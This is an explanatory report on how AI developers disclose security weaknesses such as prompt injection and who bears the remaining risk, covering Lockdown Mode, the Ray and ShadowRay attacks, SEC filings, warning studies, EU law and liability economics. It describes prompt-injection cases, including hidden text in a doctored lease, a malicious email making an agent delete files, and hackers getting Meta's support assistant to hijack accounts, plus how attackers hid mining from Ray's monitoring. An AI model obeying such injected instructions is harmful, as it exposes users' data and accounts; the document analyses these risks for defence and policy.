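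OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on the same day. It switches off or limits features an attacker could use to extract data from ChatGPT, including live web access, agent mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software rules enforce these limits, so a clever prompt can't bypass them.

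ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does more to prevent data theft than prompt injection. If a letting agent uploaded a doctored lease, its hidden text could still make ChatGPT's summary wrong, but would be much less likely to get the tenant's details sent to a stranger. A user who thinks "Lockdown" means protection against all prompt injection will trust the summary too much.

How much control users have over Lockdown Mode also depends on their type of account. At first, it was available only on enterprise, education and healthcare plans, where an administrator can assign it to selected staff and choose which apps, and which actions within them, keep working. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and smaller business accounts. Personal users can turn it on in the security settings, but they lose many of the features that people pay for. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

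Anthropic's 2025 browser pilot used both warnings and limits on the agent. Users gave the agent access to websites one at a time, and it asked for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of site, including financial services, which protects even users who never read the warnings.

In 2025, Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* warned that instructions hidden in a document or in something on the screen could lead an agent operating a Windows computer to leak data or install malware. The feature was off by default and only an administrator could turn it on, but doing so turned it on for everyone who used the machine. On a shared computer, the person who saw the warning might therefore not be the person who later opened the malicious document.

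### Ray: a warning in place of a fix

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI jobs across many computers, together called a cluster. Programmers send it code and it runs that code. Until late 2025 it had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run programs on it. In November 2023, researchers published this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.)

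The researchers reported five flaws. Anyscale, which develops Ray, announced in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of them. It gave two reasons for declining to treat the fifth, the missing login, as a vulnerability or even a bug.

The first was that Ray exists to run other people's code. Anyone allowed inside a cluster can already run whatever they like, so operators must secure it at the network boundary by keeping untrusted machines out. The second was that a login might give operators false confidence and lead them to neglect the network, creating what Anyscale called a "facade of security".

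The first reason is sound as a description of Ray. A database isn't flawed just because it lets its administrator delete tables. The second is a prediction about behaviour, but leaving out the login also relies on behaviour, because operators must secure their networks correctly. Anyscale, whose own hosted service already had a login, conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add one to Ray in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

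#### The attacks

In March 2024, the security company Oligo revealed that attackers were using exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data, a campaign it named ShadowRay. Anyscale responded with a free tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) described the affected clusters as misconfigured and warned that the tool could miss some open ports, for example where a firewall redirected traffic.

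Critics thought this left too much to operators. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* quotes Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, who argued that if Ray had no login, it could at least block access from outside the local network by default. The dispute also made the flaw harder for operators to find and fix. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* reports that Oligo called it a "shadow vulnerability" because it didn't show up in some scans. Operators whose scanners did flag it had no fixed version to install. The US government's National Vulnerability Database still marks the flaw as disputed in *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*.

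A second campaign became public in November 2025. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), it may have been running since September 2024. The attackers sent jobs to open clusters as any user would, then used Ray's own scheduling feature to run their programs on every machine in the cluster. They kept processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring, and shut down rival criminals' mining software.

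Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. These figures are rough. The same article also gives a total of 230,000 and a tenfold increase, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand, and some of the servers were decoys set up to attract attackers. But exposure clearly grew while operators had instructions in Ray's documentation to prevent it.

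#### From a warning to a default

Anyscale added the promised login in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. It requires every machine and user of the cluster to present a secret token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that the login would ship as an "opt-out", but operators had to turn it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration* treats leaving it off by default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

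Another flaw could put even operators who followed the advice at risk. A developer running Ray on a laptop, with nothing exposed to the internet, could be attacked by visiting a malicious web page. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking how they identified themselves, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change that identification. The page could also trick the browser into treating the attacker's website and the developer's machine as the same place, and then send Ray commands from inside the supposedly safe network.

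Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw, but on 17 August 2026 CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Federal civilian agencies had three days to deal with it. A token would have stopped the attack even on an older design, because a web page can't read or guess the token. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the network boundary alone, and Saglam now describes the token and the boundary as complementary protections.

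Ray's documentation describes a gradual change of default:

| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster of several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No built-in login | No built-in login |
| 2.52 | Login available, off unless the operator turns it on | The same |
| 2.59 | On by default, with an exception | The operator still has to set it up |
| 2.61 | On by default | On by default |

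The exception in 2.59 concerns a common command for starting a cluster. If no token exists, Ray starts the cluster without a login and logs a warning. From 2.61, the same command stops with an error and gives instructions for creating a token. Operators could ignore the warning, but they have to deal with the error before the cluster will start. They can still turn the login off, but they have to do so deliberately on every machine.

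Anyscale's warning had been accurate and public all along, but it didn't help people who never read it. The company's fear of false confidence may yet prove justified in some cases, since tokens travel unencrypted over plain web connections and don't expire. But an operator with a badly configured network is better protected with a token than without one.

#### A similar flaw in 2026

LMCache is an open-source program that stores intermediate results from language models so that servers can reuse them. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* reported a flaw, CVE-2026-105192, that had no fix. An attacker can run code remotely without a password if the operator has given LMCache's multiprocess server an address that other machines can reach.

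As with Ray, the danger in LMCache depends on a network setting that the operator controls, so an operator who is warned can restrict the address the same day. Ray's developers decided that open access is intended, but a missing patch doesn't show that LMCache's developers have decided the same.

### What companies tell investors

US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Misleading statements can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so companies should in theory write these filings more carefully than a blog post. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies had disclosed a type of AI risk before it caused harm.

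The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages from the filings into 24 types of risk, such as security vulnerabilities or discrimination. In the samples the researchers checked, the models' labels closely matched a human's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after.

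| Was the type of risk in the filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies more often disclosed risks that threaten them directly. Their filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, a group that includes security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies that provided the system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only used another company's system. This gap matters for dependencies because a firm that builds on another company's model may well know less about how it fails.

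Coverage has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seem to have responded more to general excitement about AI than to their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company.

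#### Meta's warning about prompt injection

Meta warned in its annual report of 29 January 2026 that its AI work exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In April, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to email addresses they controlled. They took over ordinary people's accounts as well as those of the retailer Sephora and the Obama White House.

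Under its rules, the study correctly counts this as a disclosed risk. An investor could have read in the report in January that such attacks were possible. Instagram users would have learned nothing from it about the support assistant, and reading it couldn't have helped them prevent the attack, because the weakness was in Meta's account recovery.

In its next quarterly report, on 30 April, Meta changed "may introduce" additional risks to "have introduced" them and mentioned risks to users of AI agents, but did not acknowledge the takeovers. Allmendinger and colleagues see this as an example of a company updating a general warning after the risk has materialised. It is a weak example, because the attacks had begun only 13 days earlier and Meta may not yet have understood them. The wider pattern is stronger evidence, since only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) appear in the companies' own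 filings as events that happened.

#### How far the figures go

The standard for matching an incident to a filing is lenient toward the company. The researchers checked 94 matched incidents and found that the filing described the kind of harm in 89. In nearly half of the 94, however, it did so only in a general sentence about the company's AI, which gives an operator nothing to act on.

The 50% of incidents without a match are not necessarily legal violations, because companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, and one bad answer from a chatbot may not matter to a company of Alphabet's size. The share also depends on how finely the researchers sort the risks. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if any mention of AI harm counts as a match.

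The sample leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC. This is a serious gap for AI because it excludes OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The databases also rely heavily on news coverage, so they miss failures that nobody reported. The main analysis excludes makers of components, such as a model inside another company's product. Including them added 53 incidents and barely changed the results, but incident records often don't name a component's maker.

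### Do warnings change what people do?

#### Operators

Operators can do much more with a warning than end-users can. They can restrict a network, replace a password, reduce an agent's permissions or install another version. Many don't, as the Ray case and Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways show. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 gateways accepted the example key "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026).

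These scans can't show what share of all operators ignore warnings, because operators who read Ray's documentation and closed off the network don't appear among the exposed servers. The scans do show that enough operators set up their software insecurely for criminals to profit, which is reason enough to ship software with a safe default and no working example key.

#### Warnings in browsers and phones

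Most of the good evidence on end-users comes from studies of older technology. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people simulated phishing emails in a laboratory. When the browser blocked the page and made people choose what to do, 79% heeded the warning, but only one person heeded a notice that could be overlooked.

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, the rates were a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Users therefore often heed security warnings, contrary to the common claim that nobody does. How well the same kind of warning works can depend on its design, and probably also on who uses the browser and how often the alarm is false.

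Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and only 3% of those in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Users had to accept the whole list to install the app, so they had little reason to study it. A user who must either give an AI agent access to their files or go without the agent is in much the same position.

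People pay less attention to things they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a three-week study, Vance and colleagues found that participants heeded an unchanging warning less often over time. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

#### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times an hour. In a 2026 engineering post on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company cited this figure to argue that people stop looking closely at what they approve.

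The approval rate alone can't show whether that is true. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judges every request correctly will still approve 99.9% of them. A more revealing measure would be how many dangerous requests people approve. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous and seeing who refuses it, much as employers send their staff fake phishing emails.

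Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in, so the increase in automatic approval isn't simply a sign of carelessness.

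Users can step in to correct an agent's mistake when it is visible and reversible, such as an edit to the wrong file. Interrupting an agent after it has sent a password to an attacker doesn't help. A request for approval may not reveal the problem either if the command looks sensible, and IBM's testers found developers treating a single tag from a user as consent to everything their agent did.

Showing users fewer permission requests can help more than wording the requests better. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and networks, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining requests concern actions outside the sandbox and are the ones that merit a person's attention.

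None of these studies tested a warning about hidden instructions in a document. The branch staff who see "Check the rent, dates and break clauses" on every summary will probably start ignoring it within weeks, especially if the first 200 summaries are correct. The agency could check this by putting a wrong date in a few test summaries and counting how many its staff catch. If they catch three out of ten, the agency shouldn't rely on the warning to make the summaries safe.

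### Disclosure for the few who read it

A disclosure can be useful even if most of the people it concerns never read it. Few Ray operators will have read the database entry for CVE-2023-48022, but scanners can use it, researchers cited it when they reported new attacks, and critics could hold Anyscale to its promise of a login. It is hard to say how much this pressure contributed to the login being added, because Anyscale had promised it before anyone reported an attack. Still, without a public record, outsiders would have found it harder to ask why the login took two years.

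The best evidence that such pressure works comes from mining. In 2010, US law began to require mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records, which were already public, in their financial reports. Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with others in a 2017 study and found that injuries fell by about 13%. The miners had gained no new information, but managers knew that investors now saw the records in financial reports they used. Allmendinger and colleagues cite this result along with an audit of commercial AI systems. After the audit, the companies it named narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people.

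AI companies' safety documents usually aren't easy to compare. In 2024 and 2025, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

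These frameworks cover much larger dangers than a doctored lease, and the scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. But the scoring shows how experts can turn documents that few customers would read into something a buyer or regulator can use. A buyer can ask a supplier why it doesn't make a commitment that its competitor makes, and an investor can see which company has nobody in charge of risk.

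Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in companies' commitments, which make it difficult to establish later whether a company kept its word. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why. Where no change log exists, a reader has to compare the old and new texts line by line to notice the changes.

OpenAI keeps a public change log for its latest major system card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card appeared on 3 September, and six days later OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An operator that had approved the model on the first day could see exactly what had changed in the card and decide whether to test the model again.

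## Who bears the remaining risk in law and in contracts

Suppose a landlord's hidden text makes a lease firm's chatbot leave a rent increase out of its summary. The letting agency relies on the summary, and the tenant signs a lease they can't afford. The firm had warned the agency in writing about exactly this threat. Whether the warning shifts the loss from the firm to the agency depends on the country, the kind of loss and their contract.

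### UK law

Provision 3.2 of the Code requires developers to pass on information about threats, but it doesn't cover who pays if an attack succeeds. Because the Code is voluntary, a developer that ignores 3.2 faces no fine under it, and the tenant can't sue under it.

The Code could still matter indirectly. If the agency writes it into the contract, failing to give notice becomes a breach. A judge in a negligence case could also treat the Code as evidence of what a careful developer does. The notice would then show that the firm was open with its customers, but also prove that it knew about the threat when it sold the chatbot.

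English law makes it hard to recover a purely financial loss by suing for negligence unless the other side took on some responsibility towards the claimant. A letting agent who advises a tenant may have taken on that responsibility, but the firm probably hasn't, because it has never dealt with the tenant. The tenant would therefore most likely claim against the agency, which would then try to recover the money from the firm under their contract.

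Since 2018, UK regulations have required larger cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to data centres and the larger companies that run other organisations' IT, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. As introduced, the bill would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Cloud companies would also have to tell any customers likely to be harmed.

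The reporting duties would help the lease firm if somebody broke into its storage provider. But they cover incidents, so they wouldn't require notice of a permanent weakness in a model. A model company would be subject to them only if its service counts as cloud computing or a regulator designates it.

### The EU AI Act

If the firm sold its chatbot to agencies in Dublin, the EU AI Act would apply too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The Act's "providers" and "deployers" roughly correspond to developers and operators.

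Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. For these systems, a warning can't replace a feasible fix. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page in its online edition of the Act, requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks they can't remove where appropriate, and give deployers information. The residual risk must also be "judged to be acceptable", so disclosing an unacceptable risk doesn't make it lawful. The Act doesn't define an acceptable level, so the first judgement is largely left to the provider.

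The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for deployers to state the expected level of cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Hidden instructions in a document are such a circumstance. Unlike 3.2, this duty is binding, and the information must be complete and comprehensible. But Article 13 only requires informing deployers, whereas 3.2 requires the operator to tell end-users.

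The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Nobody can make a language model fully resistant to such inputs. Article 15 requires only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and it remains unclear how much resistance is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Gardhouse and colleagues add that accuracy, which Article 15 also requires, is hard to define for an agent whose task has no single correct result.

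#### When an operator becomes the provider

A chatbot that summarises leases probably isn't high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if an agency adapts it to rank job applicants, and the agency becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which lawmakers voted to amend in June 2026, the chatbot's original provider must then tell the agency about known limitations and failure modes, share technical documentation and give it access for testing.

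The firm has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. This is fair to the firm, which shouldn't have to support a use it ruled out. But an agency that overlooks or ignores that one sentence in the documentation gets less help from the firm, even though high-risk uses are the most dangerous.

A disclaimer is less effective at keeping a product out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk despite a disclaimer in its terms of service. This applies if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

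Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This would help a small provider whose suppliers ignore its questionnaires. Suppliers of public open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

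#### Duties that already apply

The European Commission's *Article 53* covers general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. A model's developer must give businesses that build on it enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The developer can withhold trade secrets, and developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

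The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the postponed dates for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Model company to companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions for high-risk systems (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
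| Help for a new provider (Article 25) | Original provider to new provider | The same |
| Written agreement (Article 25) | Supplier to provider of a high-risk system | The same |

For the next year, a model company has to explain its model's limitations to the maker of a recruitment tool, but the AI Act doesn't yet require the toolmaker to tell employers about them.

Authorities can fine companies that break the Act, but the fines don't compensate the tenant. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

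### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It generally does not cover a service that customers use only through a website, but if the lease firm offered a phone app, the Act would cover the app and the online service that makes it work.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to carry out due diligence on third-party components, including free open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. This is stricter than the Code, which requires due diligence but doesn't oblige an operator to tell a library's maintainers about a flaw.

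Manufacturers must also tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. As under the AI Act, they must make the product secure as well. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this rule could ban any product whose model follows hidden instructions. But the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a company could argue that limited permissions make the weakness hard to exploit in its product. Regulators will have to decide when to accept that argument.

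The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting its product's security, has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. These rules cover incidents like the malicious LiteLLM release in October, if the gateway counts as a product on the EU market.

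### Product liability

The EU's new compensation rules take effect within days. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said after 9 December, but a May 2026 correction changed the date.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Liability doesn't depend on fault, so an injured person must prove a defect, the damage, and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in the text published by the Council of the EU associate this approach with the "fair apportionment of risk" in modern production. A recital reproduced by the legal website Lexaris treats software as a product, even if customers use it through the cloud, and treats AI system providers as manufacturers.

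Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* describes another recital, under which a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Labelling and instructions are among the circumstances a court considers, so a warning is still relevant.

#### How a warning would work in court

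Suppose a consumer buys an AI agent to tidy their email and files. The developer has warned that hidden instructions can mislead the agent. A malicious email then makes it delete the family's photos.

If a court finds the agent defective, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the developer's liability, whether that party is the attacker or a reseller that failed to forward the warning. The developer can't rely on its terms of service either, because a contract can't exclude liability to the injured person.

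The developer may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own warning about prompt injection would defeat that defence by showing that it knew of the defect. The defence doesn't cover a widely known defect, even if nobody can fully fix it.

A warning can help the developer if the injured person was also at fault. If the agent asked for confirmation before deleting files and the owner turned off that request despite a clear explanation, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. A court would find it harder to fault an owner who only failed to read page 95 of a system card.

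#### The limits of the directive

The tenant with the unaffordable lease can't claim the excess rent under the directive, which covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. The agency can't claim under it either, because only natural persons can. Both would need another legal basis, such as national negligence law or a contract.

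When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The maker of a defective component can be one of these companies, so a company that supplies an AI model could be liable alongside the developer of the finished product. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the others.

The rules make exceptions for small and non-commercial suppliers. A manufacturer can agree in a contract not to recover money from a small software supplier, and the lease firm could ask for such a clause if a larger company built the chatbot into its product. Free software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer's library into its product is still liable for the harm it causes, and cannot recover any of the money from the volunteer.

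### What the terms of service say

AI companies' standard terms put the risk on users. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat from an EU customer's viewpoint. They archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025 and reviewed them using 59 questions. Two people read each service's terms. The readers disagreed on 86 answers across the six services and settled each one with a colleague experienced in legal terms.

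| Term | Services, out of six |
|---|---|
| The user is liable for inputs and outputs | 6 |
| The provider accepts liability for outputs | 0 |
| The terms explain how users can meet their responsibilities | 0 |
| The provider gives any assurance of accuracy or performance | 0 |
| The service can change without notice | 6 |
| Breaking the rules can lead to suspension or termination | 6 |

Pandit and colleagues object that users can't fully control what they are liable for. An output depends on the user's request, the model and a system prompt that the user never sees. In a prompt injection attack, it also depends on text supplied by the attacker. A user who summarises a doctored document could therefore be responsible to others for a mistake that the attacker caused the provider's model to make.

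A clause in Mistral's terms prohibits the customer from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it. The AI Act places reporting duties on providers and deployers, but the terms don't distinguish them from individual consumers. A consumer who reads the clause might well conclude that they aren't allowed to report a dangerous failure.

The terms may be less enforceable than they look. Many of the clauses apply only as far as the law permits, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair one. Pandit and colleagues consider several clauses potentially unfair under the EU's 1993 directive on consumer contracts, and they call DeepSeek's clause that only Chinese law applies unfair. They didn't examine help pages or system cards, so guidance may exist outside the contract. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have since changed some of their terms or policies, but a preliminary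 check found that several of the problems remain.

The study leaves out business terms, which would govern the lease firm's account. As a business, the firm doesn't have the protection against unfair terms that consumers have. Where the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies, an exclusion of liability in standard terms between UK businesses has to be reasonable. A judge can consider whether the customer knew about the term and could have bought from another supplier without accepting it.

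A threat notice might therefore shift more risk in a contract between two businesses than in one between a company and a consumer. A model company could argue that the firm using its model knew about prompt injection, paid a low price and built the chatbot anyway. The firm could reply that every competing model had the same weakness and came with the same clause. Model companies' standard terms often choose the law of another country, so a judge might never apply the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

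### Should the operator bear the risk?

The argument for holding the operator responsible is that it knows and controls how the model is used. Only the agency knows that its office system copies the rent from a summary into reminder letters, and only it can stop that. The model company can't foresee every use of a model that thousands of businesses build on. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's risks may appear only once someone connects a model to particular tools and data.

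The operator also decides whether to use the product, and profits from it. If developers had to pay for every harm, they would raise prices for careful and careless customers alike, or forbid useful applications because a few are dangerous. The same weakness in a model can pose a greater risk in a hospital than in a joke generator. On this view, an accurate notice lets each operator weigh the risk against the benefit, and an operator that accepts the risk should bear the consequences.

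One argument for making the developer bear the remaining risk is that operators can't inspect or repair the model themselves. The agency can't retrain the model, read its code, or check whether the notice describes the whole problem. Another is that a developer that improves the model protects every customer at once, whereas a thousand operators with the same notice would each have to build a workaround, and some would do it badly.

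Disclosure can also reduce the pressure to fix a flaw. A notice costs almost nothing to write. If it shifts the loss to somebody else, the developer saves money by writing notices instead of making expensive repairs, and by describing difficult problems as impossible. Ray's operators had accurate instructions for two years while attackers broke into their clusters, and the login requirement eventually added protected people who had never read those instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues point to US experience of software companies shifting risk management onto end-users, which works badly when those users lack practical control.

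Both sides are right about different precautions. Only the agency can have its staff check the rent before a letter goes out, and only the developer can change the model. The notice can sensibly transfer to the operator only the job of taking the precautions it describes that the operator can carry out, so it is a mistake to treat it as transferring the whole threat.

#### What experts said

Experts in a large survey favoured placing more responsibility on developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

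The experts rated how responsible each group was for addressing a risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily), and how vulnerable the group was to that risk on a similar scale. Developers of general-purpose models had median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most. People affected by AI mostly got 2 to 3 for responsibility but 4 to 5 for vulnerability, and users were rated about as vulnerable.

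The experts rated cloud and data suppliers as the least vulnerable group, with a median of 2 for most risks, and assigned them comparatively little responsibility. They considered these suppliers more exposed to a few risks, including AI security vulnerabilities. The experts' comments suggest that the category was too broad, since a company that rents out computers and one that sells data have different responsibilities.

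The ratings don't show who should pay for harm. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and asked for a single score covering all three. Since model developers have the most technical ability, they would tend to score highly even if experts thought operators should pay. The article is also inconsistent about users, who have "at most" moderate responsibility in its results and moderate to high responsibility in its discussion.

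The panel may not be typical of experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data can't resolve. Still, only a very large bias would reverse the gap between developers and the people affected.

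### What liability does to incentives

In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell analysed how liability rules affect the care people take. A company that looks only at its own costs will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm the company would otherwise have to pay for. The best outcome for society is the lowest total cost of precautions and remaining harm.

Suppose hidden instructions would cost one agency's tenants £10,000 a year if nobody did anything. The lease firm can prevent 70% of the harm by improving the chatbot, which costs £40,000 a year, or £2,000 for each of its 20 agencies. The agency can prevent half of whatever harm is left by having staff check summaries, which costs £1,000 a year.

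| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Agency only | £1,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 |
| Firm only | £2,000 | £3,000 | £5,000 |
| Both | £3,000 | £1,500 | £4,500 |

The best outcome is for both to act. Whether they do depends on who pays for the harm.

| Who pays for the harm | Who acts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants | Nobody | £10,000 |
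| The agency, because it received a notice | Agency | £6,000 |
| The firm | Firm | £5,000 |
| Firm and agency, half each | Only one of them | £5,000 or £6,000 |
| The firm, unless the agency skipped its check | Both | £4,500 |

If the notice moves the whole loss to the agency, the firm saves £2,000 by leaving the chatbot as it is, but everyone together is £1,500 worse off than they could be. If the firm has to pay for everything instead, the agency has no financial reason to check.

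If the firm and the agency split the loss equally, neither saves enough to justify acting once the other has acted. Once the agency checks its summaries, the firm's improvement would prevent another £3,500 of harm, but the firm's half of that is £1,750, less than the £2,000 the improvement costs. If the firm acts first, the agency's check prevents £1,500 of harm, and the agency's £750 share doesn't cover the £1,000 cost.

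Under the last rule, the firm improves the chatbot because it pays for most of the harm, and the agency checks the summaries because it would be liable if it didn't. A negligence rule can produce the same total. If the firm pays only when it fails to improve the chatbot, the firm will still improve it, and the agency will check the summaries because it pays for the harm that is left. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining £1,500.

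In theory, the parties could also reach the best outcome by bargaining. An agency that bears the whole loss would gain £3,500 from the improvement, so it should be willing to pay the firm £2,000 to make it. That amount from each of the 20 agencies would cover the £40,000 the firm needs, but each agency would rather let the others pay. The agencies would also struggle to check that the improvement works.

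The result depends on the number of agencies. With 200, the improvement would cost only £200 each, and the case for making the firm act would be much stronger. With three, it would cost more than £13,000 each, and staff checks alone would be the better choice. A developer's fix usually gets cheaper per customer as the product spreads, while every new operator has to pay for its own checks.

The product liability directive resembles the last rule in the table, since the manufacturer pays but the injured person's own fault can reduce the amount. The directive doesn't cover the tenants' losses, though, so the firm and the agency would have to write a similar rule into their contract. The firm could agree to cover losses from hidden instructions as long as the agency keeps the original clauses on screen and has a person check each summary. The notice would then define what the agency has to do,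 and the firm would still be responsible for its own share of the work.

Such a promise is worth only as much as the firm can pay. If one doctored template caused £2 million of losses across 40 branches, a firm with six employees would probably go bankrupt, and the agency or its tenants would bear the rest. Shavell also showed that a company has too little reason to be careful if the harm it could cause exceeds everything it owns. The agency could require the firm to carry insurance, but it should read the policy first, because an insurer may exclude threats the firm already knew about.
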